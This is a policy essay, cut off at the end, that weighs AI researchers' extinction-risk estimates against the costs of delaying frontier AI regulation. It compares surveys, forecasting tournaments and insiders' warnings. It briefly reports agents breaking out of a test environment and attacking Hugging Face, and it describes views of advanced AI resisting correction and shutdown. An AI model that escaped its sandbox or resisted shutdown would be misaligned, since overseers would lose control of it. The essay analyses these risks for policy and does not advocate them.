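# What AI Researchers' Extreme-Risk Estimates Imply for Delaying Frontier AI Regulation

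## The argument against delay and the decision it addresses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them. Some researchers who work on these systems think they pose a substantial extreme risk, meaning a risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The informal name for a person's estimate of that chance is p(doom). Advocates of regulation use such estimates to argue that if the danger is real and binding rules could reduce it, each year of delay causes large expected harm. Critics answer that the estimates are guesses, that early rules have drawbacks too, and that this kind of argument can justify anything if the imagined disaster is terrible enough. The decision is whether legislators, above all the US Congress, should impose binding rules on frontier developers now or wait until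 they know more.

### The warnings of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, and because of the pressure to win. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, put his audience at more than 100 million people overnight.

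Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed their replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years and that senior staff tended to worry more than junior staff.

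Only Hubinger gave a probability, with a horizon of ten years and no explanation of how it was derived. Coxon reported what other people believe, with a horizon of about four years. These statements give little basis for calculating the harm from delay. Axios called it reckless to ignore the warnings but conceded that nobody can validate them.

The heads of the companies joined in within days. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Amodei's most specific fear was smaller than Hubinger's. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei worried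 that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People would survive that catastrophe and could rebuild, so its risk should be calculated separately from the risk of extinction.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu proposed a mandatory "kill switch", Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican,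 and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the House had four days of session left before the November election, and its leaders planned to spend floor time on a data center bill. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

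In posts on September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes these posts and his complaint that only China gains from such fears. His administration's record was less uniform. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted a marked change in what Trump's officials said and did after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

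No federal law on frontier AI was in force in the United States in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills before Congress on December 4, one of them still a discussion draft. Without a statute, the executive branch started a voluntary security review of new models in August, and the SI Force, a White House task force on AI, later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in state bills and elsewhere, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

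### The premises

Stripped of the politics, the case against further delay runs as follows.

1. Probability: some informed researchers assign a substantial probability to extreme risk.
2. Effect: binding rules on frontier AI could lower that probability.
3. Stakes: the loss would be vast, and nobody could reverse it.
4. Conclusion: waiting for such rules therefore has a high expected cost.

The argument has a gap at each end. After September 2026, hardly anyone can deny that some researchers assign a high probability to extreme outcomes, but the conclusion also requires that other people should take the probability to be substantial. And a high expected loss from waiting is a reason to legislate only if the expected loss from acting is lower, and if governments should base the decision on expected loss.

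Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, tries to close the first gap by shifting the burden of proof. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This argument does not depend on Hubinger's 10 percent, but it also does not supply another number to use in a cost estimate, which needs one.

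### Expected value, hazard rate and tail risk

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an $800 bicycle kept outside has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the expected loss is $40. A better lock that halves the chance of theft is worth $20 a year, so a cyclist who waits a year to buy one loses $20 in expectation, even though the bicycle will probably not be stolen. The expected loss from delaying regulation is the yearly chance of catastrophe, times the share of that chance the rules would remove, times the value of what would be lost, summed over the years of delay. This is harder to estimate than the cyclist's loss because there are no records of how often AI causes catastrophes, as there are for bicycle thefts, and what would be lost could not be replaced.

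A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Suppose an old boiler that has survived so far has a 10 percent chance of failing each winter. Its chance of lasting ten winters is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so its chance of failing within the decade is about 65 percent. People often confuse yearly chances with ten-year chances. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. To estimate the risk of a single year of delay, we have to convert that figure into yearly chances, and Hubinger did not say whether he thinks the danger is spread evenly over the decade or concentrated toward its end.

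Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare, extreme outcomes. A household might break $200 worth of glass and crockery a year, and also face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that destroys its $400,000 house. The fire risk costs $400 a year on average, twice as much as the breakages, though most households never have such a fire. Thirty years without a fire would be nearly as likely with that risk as without it, so the owner can learn very little from them. Similarly, the fact that no AI system has yet caused an extreme catastrophe is weak evidence against a hazard of 1 percent a year, and even weaker evidence against a smaller one.

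### Two kinds of delay

Regulatory delay is the time before binding rules on frontier AI take effect. Development delay is how long those rules postpone AI capabilities and their benefits. A law requiring companies to report serious accidents would end the regulatory delay if it took effect next month, and would hardly slow development. A pause like the one Sanders wants would slow development a great deal. Companies can also slow down without a law. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

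Much of the September dispute conflated these. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that "we can't pause" because China won't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That objection applies to Sanders's bill and to the July request from more than 1,200 AI company employees for Washington's help in building the means to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It applies much less to the September 16 letter to the Senate, in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Whether those would slow anyone down depends on how Congress wrote them.

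Even after legislators decide to regulate, rules take time to come into effect, which adds to any delay. Bengio points out that laws, agencies and treaties take years, if not decades, to put in place, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In June 2026 Amodei made a similar complaint that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses, though he granted that governments are often slow for good reason. If they are right about the timing, a legislature that waits for clear evidence will not have rules in place until several years after that evidence appears.

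### Which premise each objection attacks

Trump's "hoax" claim disputes the probability premise. His adviser David Sacks does the same when he says that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactures the alarm, as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*. A milder and more common version is that AI companies talk up the danger to advertise the power of their products. These theories assume that people are voicing a fear they do not have, and the evidence is mostly against them. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left. Hubinger told the public that his own employer had no plan for the central problem, which is unlikely to help sell its products.

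The more serious doubt is that sincere people can still be wrong. The writer Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was badly wrong about the date, but the direction of the prediction looks less foolish now, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Answering this doubt would take some reason to think that researchers can forecast this sort of event, and Coxon's lost equity doesn't provide one.

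Other critics question the effect of regulation without disputing the probability. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's warning does not say what anyone should do. The missing plan that Hubinger remarked on makes the difficulty worse, because a legislature cannot order companies to apply a remedy that nobody has found, though it can order them to test, disclose or stop. Even the lawmakers behind the strongest state laws have limited faith in legislation here. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said that coordinated pacing among the companies is probably the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments act. But they insisted that such pacing would not replace government action.

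A law can also make matters worse. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would suspend for three years the state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock thinks it is the best federal framework yet proposed but still judges it harmful on balance as written, because it would displace so much state law. The effect premise can therefore be true of one bill and false of another, so it has to be defended for a specific bill rather than for regulation in general. The best evidence for the premise is the weakness of the alternative, voluntary transparency. As the ARI letter says, voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and sponsor of that state's law, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.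 That is a fair case for making the rules binding, but neither the letter nor Bores estimates how much of the danger binding rules would remove.

The four-step argument omits some costs. One is delayed benefits, which Amodei himself acknowledges when he writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits". Bengio replies that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later if the alternative is a risk that everyone dies. This is right if the risk is substantial and the delay is short, but the patients who die in the meantime should also be counted. Another cost is reduced competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the fear that complex certification would entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security teams, at the expense of startups and open-source developers. Trump wonders why company heads would ask for regulation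 that could bankrupt them. The two complaints cannot both be true of the same rule, so it would help to know which rule each critic has in mind.

Of the downsides the argument omits, the administration stresses rivalry with China most. If China pulled ahead in AI, Bessent said, "nothing else matters". This objection is partly about the effect premise, since an American statute does not bind a Chinese laboratory. As a claim about downsides, though, it has the same form as the argument it is supposed to defeat. Both cite a loss so great that it outweighs every other consideration, without giving a probability. Someone who distrusts this reasoning when Coxon applies it to extinction should distrust it here too.

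A reader might accept the argument's premises and conclusion but still refuse to base policy on expected value. If a loss is large enough, its expected value is large even when its probability is tiny. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so this method would justify a law against almost any imaginable catastrophe. That is a good objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but it has much less force against a figure like Hubinger's, because few people would consider it fanatical to take precautions against a one-in-ten danger. The dispute then depends on whether his figure is credible.

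Decision theory does not always support the precautionary principle, the rule that society should guard against grave harms before the proof is in, though Bengio writes as though it does. An expected-value calculation needs a probability and weighs the downsides of both acting and waiting, while the precautionary principle can be applied without a probability. That makes the principle attractive to someone who distrusts all the estimates, but that person then has to explain why Congress should apply it to a runaway AI and not to the Chinese victory Bessent warns of.

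## Finding out what AI researchers believe about extreme risk

Finding out how common Hubinger's and Coxon's fears are requires asking many researchers the same question, preferably without relying on those who came forward because they were already worried. Several teams have tried since 2016, but they asked different people different questions, and their headline figures for the chance of catastrophe range from 0.38 percent to 34 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest comes from how the questions were worded and who chose to answer.

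### The AI Impacts survey

The largest collection of probability estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people answered, 15 percent of those whose addresses worked. The journal version came out in October 2025, but people answered the survey in October 2023, almost three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

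The team told every respondent to assume that machines will one day do all tasks better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The team then randomly assigned each respondent one of three direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first question was about future AI advances causing this outcome, the second was about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third was about future AI advances causing it within 100 years.

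| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the general question, about one respondent in ten gave the worst outcome a probability of 25 percent or more.

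None of these questions covers a single decade, the period Hubinger had in mind. The closest has a 100-year limit. Its median answer was 5 percent, half his figure, even though it covers a period ten times as long and includes disempowerment as well as death. Hubinger is therefore much more pessimistic than the typical published researcher was in 2023. Many researchers may still share his view, since 41 percent of those who got the 100-year question gave 10 percent or more, but nobody asked them how much of that risk falls in the next ten years.

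The survey questions also did not specify what governments would do in the meantime. A researcher might answer 5 percent because she expects regulators to step in before things go wrong, and would answer 15 percent if she knew they wouldn't. Another might answer 5 percent while expecting no useful regulation. The survey cannot distinguish these two answers, even though they have very different implications for the value of regulation.

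The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Faster progress since then may have raised these estimates, but it would be rash to assume that it has. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results.

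### Do most researchers give 10 percent or more?

Only one of the survey's four question wordings supports the claim, often made by advocates of regulation, that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. That question, about losing control of AI, went to about a quarter of the respondents, and 51 percent of the 661 who answered put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the result is indistinguishable from an even split. Combining the three direct questions gives about 47 percent.

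Grace and colleagues write in one passage that these shares gave "greater than" 10 percent and in others that they gave "at least" 10 percent. "At least" must be correct, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10 percent, and it would have been higher if 51 percent of people had answered above 10. The difference matters because 10 is a popular round number, so the share of researchers above it must be smaller than the share at or above it.

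On each of the four wordings, a majority gave at least 5 percent. That is a striking view for a profession to hold of its own work, and advocates would lose little by citing it instead of the weaker claim.

### How far the wording moves the answers

A narrow event cannot be likelier than a broader event that contains it. Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which advances in AI could lead to extinction, so the loss-of-control question should have drawn lower answers, but its median was twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022. The two questions went to different people, so no one gave inconsistent answers. But the groups were random, so the loss-of-control wording itself raised the estimates, probably because it gave people a mechanism to picture.

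The general question shows a larger discrepancy. Extremely bad outcomes should include extinction and permanent disempowerment, among other things, yet respondents gave them a mean of 9 percent, compared with 14 to 19 percent for extinction and disempowerment alone. This time, mostly the same people answered both questions. A few may think humanity could permanently lose power and still do all right. The format is a more likely explanation, because people who must divide 100 points among five outcomes have fewer to give any one of them than people who consider a single outcome by itself. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians but not for the means, and an expected-value calculation would normally use something closer to a mean.

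Answers about timing were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. Respondents who had to name the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. When the team asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although it is hard to see how machines could do every task better than people and still be decades away from doing every job.

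Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, found the most extreme case when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If AI researchers respond similarly, a median of 5 percent could be an artefact of the answer format.

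AI Impacts' *FAQ* reasonably replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Anyone who reads the fives as inflated tiny numbers must also explain why many respondents gave 10, 20 or 50 percent. Some respondents probably did inflate a small number, but the reply rules out the idea that researchers meant one in a million. It is weaker evidence that they meant 5 percent rather than 2. Someone who wants to say "unlikely, but not silly" could enter either, and the expected harm from delay would be two and a half times as large at 5 percent as at 2.

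It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. The direct questions combine human extinction with a future in which people survive but are disempowered. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It also acknowledges signs that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and researchers seem in conversation to worry more about outcomes short of extinction. A headline of "5 percent chance of extinction" therefore overstates what the median researcher said.

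### Who answered and who did not

Eighty-five percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that even if the people who quit or skipped questions were exactly the least worried 5 percent at each stage, the medians would still be 5 percent.

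The remaining possible source of bias is the people who never started the survey, and a modest difference in response rates could shift the result. On the general question, 58 percent of respondents put at least 5 percent on an extremely bad outcome. The survey would have found the same 58 percent if only half the profession gave estimates that high, but those researchers replied at a rate of a little over 17 percent and the others at a little under 13. If the gap in response rates were any larger, the true median would be below 5 percent.

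Differences of that size did occur between other groups. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. But these gaps are not evidence that the respondents were more worried than the people who didn't reply. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median on the extinction questions, 5 percent. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and their median was 10 percent, so a fuller sample might have given slightly higher estimates.

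The best evidence against a serious bias is that respondents who had given the social impact of superhuman machines little or no thought also gave a median of 5 percent. They can hardly have taken the survey to promote a cause. Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9 percent. (An appendix table puts the share of this second group who gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10 percent at 71 percent. This is hard to square with the 5 percent median for the more thoughtful respondents in the very next table, and is best ignored.)

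A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues provides a less reassuring outside check. They asked a similar group, authors at two of the same conferences, and about a fifth replied. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate in that survey for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. The two results are compatible with the typical researcher thinking the chance is a few percent but having no firm view of the exact figure.

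Senior researchers answered much like everyone else. Among those whose work had at least 10,000 citations, 56 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent overall. Among people with at least twenty years in their field, the share was 48 percent. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff worry more than junior staff may be true of Anthropic, but it was not true of the profession in 2023.

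### Why 3 percent and 5 percent do not conflict

A later and larger survey from University College London (UCL) seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. The survey asked respondents to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI, but did not ask for probabilities. Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk, far fewer than malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) or misinformation (8.8 percent). 87 percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are about equal to them, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

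The 3 percent is a share of people, whereas the 5 percent from AI Impacts is the probability that the median respondent gave. If you asked a hundred drivers what worries them most about their car, most would mention repairs or the price of fuel, and perhaps three would say dying in it. If you then asked all hundred how likely they are to die in a crash one day, a typical answer might be 1 percent. The answers to the first question don't show that the other 97 consider fatal crashes impossible or seat belts unnecessary.

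The AI Impacts respondents show that the two findings are compatible. When Grace and colleagues asked which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 86 percent named the spread of false information, more than any other scenario. And 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Plenty of people evidently expect AI to do more good than harm, worry mainly about false information, and still put the chance of the end of humanity at at least one in twenty.

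The UCL researchers are partly aware of this. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they explain that the answers are useful for showing how researchers perceive risks now, not for predicting anything. That is right, but it makes their answer to the title's question, "our survey suggests not", hard to defend. Respondents could name only one top worry, so the survey shows that existential risk is seldom the top one, not that researchers are unconcerned about it.

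Even the 3 percent depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) as separate categories. Hubinger's complaint that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence might well have been counted under alignment and control. If no answer was counted in more than one of the three categories, they total 8.4 percent, just behind misinformation. That is still a small minority, but a less negligible one than the abstract implies.

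O'Donovan and colleagues have a deeper objection to the AI Impacts survey, which is that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They have a point, since a median of 5 percent looks more like knowledge than it should. But the published spread of answers shows a good deal of variety, and a legislator can't learn from a list of people's top worries whether a danger is large enough to act on. AI Impacts also points out that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

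The UCL survey's method is the weaker of the two. It did not pay respondents, and its reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. The team analysed answers from about 4 percent of the 99,516 people it invited. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies that build frontier AI.

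Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median estimate of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, but most did not favor slower AI progress. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, 35 percent chose slower and 39 percent chose faster. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, though 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Anyone who cites the 5 percent estimate as a mandate for a pause should also mention these views.

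### Two pictures of what AI is

Individual views behind the averages range from finding the idea absurd to thinking disaster nearly certain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it effectively zero. To find out why views differ so much, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading conference, and got 111 replies, a 10 percent response rate. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew certain technical terms from ordinary machine learning and AI safety.

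The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster think of AI as a tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overdone. People in the second think of advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and may resist correction. The claim that we can always turn AIs off separates the two clusters well. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated it 1.3 on average, and academics rated it 2.9.

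The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Field suggests that better communication would help. It might, but some researchers may know little about safety research because they were already unconcerned. A researcher who finds the premise silly has no reason to read the literature. Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it can't show the direction of causation.

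Field's sample is too small, and too dependent on his own contacts, to show how common each view is. Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field belonged to. Across the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures add up to more than 100 percent, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Quoting only one of the figures could therefore mislead readers about what the respondents believe.

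If researchers' disagreement is about what kind of thing AI will be, a median of 5 percent may describe hardly anyone's view. It may just fall between the estimates of researchers who are confident the risk is close to zero and those who are confident an extreme outcome is quite likely.

### Forecasters and safety leaders

The lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters, 3 percent among the AI experts, and 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk generally.

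The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 10 percent. The AI group was small because the tournament's 59 subject experts also included specialists in nuclear and biological risks. The difference between the AI experts' 3 percent and the 5 percent from AI Impacts doesn't show that the researchers disagreed, because the tournament asked only about extinction, while the AI Impacts questions also covered disempowerment. Whether superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts on such a question depends on how well their skill at short-range forecasting carries over to it.

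People who work on the problem full time are at the other end. Before a summit on existential security in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

Two things inflate this figure as an estimate of what AI researchers believe. Nearly everyone who attends such a summit has already concluded that the risks are serious, so the sample overrepresents that belief. The question also did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war and pandemics. Some remarked that the answer depends heavily on the definition. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment would not necessarily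 make the future bad. The figure is good evidence of what leaders in the safety movement think, but weak evidence about the wider profession.

### The view from inside the companies

None of these surveys specifically sampled staff at the frontier companies, the people Coxon was talking about. The closest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July appeal to Washington, which had 1,171 signatures in one published version. Nolan lists Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

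The signatories agree that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They do not say how large the risk is. They ask for an international effort to develop tools that could be used to pace automated AI research across the whole frontier, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause.

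Their reasons vary too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination might become necessary. Dawn Song's comment is about AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger wrote about governance and the public interest. Someone could sign for any of these reasons whether their p(doom) was 1 percent or 50 percent.

A petition has no response rate, because nobody counts the people who read it and decline. It is also easier to sign when the boss has already signed, as Amodei had. But the statement shows, as the surveys cannot, that people at the top of the companies worry about losing control, not only academics and safety teams. It supports Coxon's claim that many people who build AI take the danger seriously. No survey yet supports his stronger claim, that they think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

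A 2026 poll by the Council on Foreign Relations has little bearing on extreme risk. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* summarizes the poll, which asked foreign policy experts about the world of 2035. The takeaways include no probability of extinction, and these experts have no special knowledge of how AI works. They do know about government, however, and only 5 percent of them expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These answers are some evidence about how long regulatory delay may last if nobody tries to shorten it.

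### Who was asked what

| Source | Who answered | When | Question | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | Probability of an extremely bad outcome; probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI | 15% | Medians of 5% or 10%, means from 9% to 19% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries them most; balance of benefits and risks | 7.6% opened it, about 4% analysed | 3.4% name existential risk; 87% say benefits outweigh or balance risks |
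| Field | 111 researchers and engineers | Published January 2025 | Agreement with nine statements about AI | 10% | 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say people overstate them |
| Karger and colleagues' tournament | 88 superforecasters, 59 subject experts, 15 existential-risk specialists | 2022 | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Tournament | Medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
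| Summit attendees | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Only those who agreed to publication | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies | July 2026 | Support for building tools to pace AI development | Petition | No probability |
| Brandt and Segal | 350 foreign policy experts | 2026 | AI and world order in 2035 | None given | 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up; no extinction figure |

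## Judging how credible the estimates are

A survey can show what researchers believe without giving others a reason to believe it. People take a weather forecaster's 30 percent seriously because they know roughly how it was produced and how often such forecasts come true. Nobody knows either about Hubinger's 10 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the fullest case for keeping all these estimates out of policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that an official who restricts what people may do because of a probability owes those people an explanation of where it came from, and they think nobody can supply one. They don't object to forecasting extinction from AI as an academic exercise.

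### No data and no theory

A forecaster might try to persuade a sceptic with past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the answer by only 20 percent or so. A reference class is harder to choose for political events. When Greece nearly left the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, though the superforecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

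Even plentiful data can give unreliable estimates of extreme events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become steadily rarer as they get deadlier, and extends the trend to an attack that kills everybody. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of such an attack over fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take the figure seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it by another seven, so a slight bend in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

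When data are lacking, a good theory sometimes helps. No one has seen an asteroid strike big enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is attempts to calculate how much computing power a human-level system would need, assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

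That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between those groups at a factor of at least 100. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money on offer for doing it well, but few changed their minds. In their written reasons, they speculated a good deal about what a superintelligence might do and offered no quantitative models.

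The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about Hubinger's figure, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". (She also gives its deadline as 2030, but Hubinger said within the next decade.) These critics are right about the origin of the numbers. Hubinger's percentage is a judgement, not a measurement.

### An error that a track record would hide

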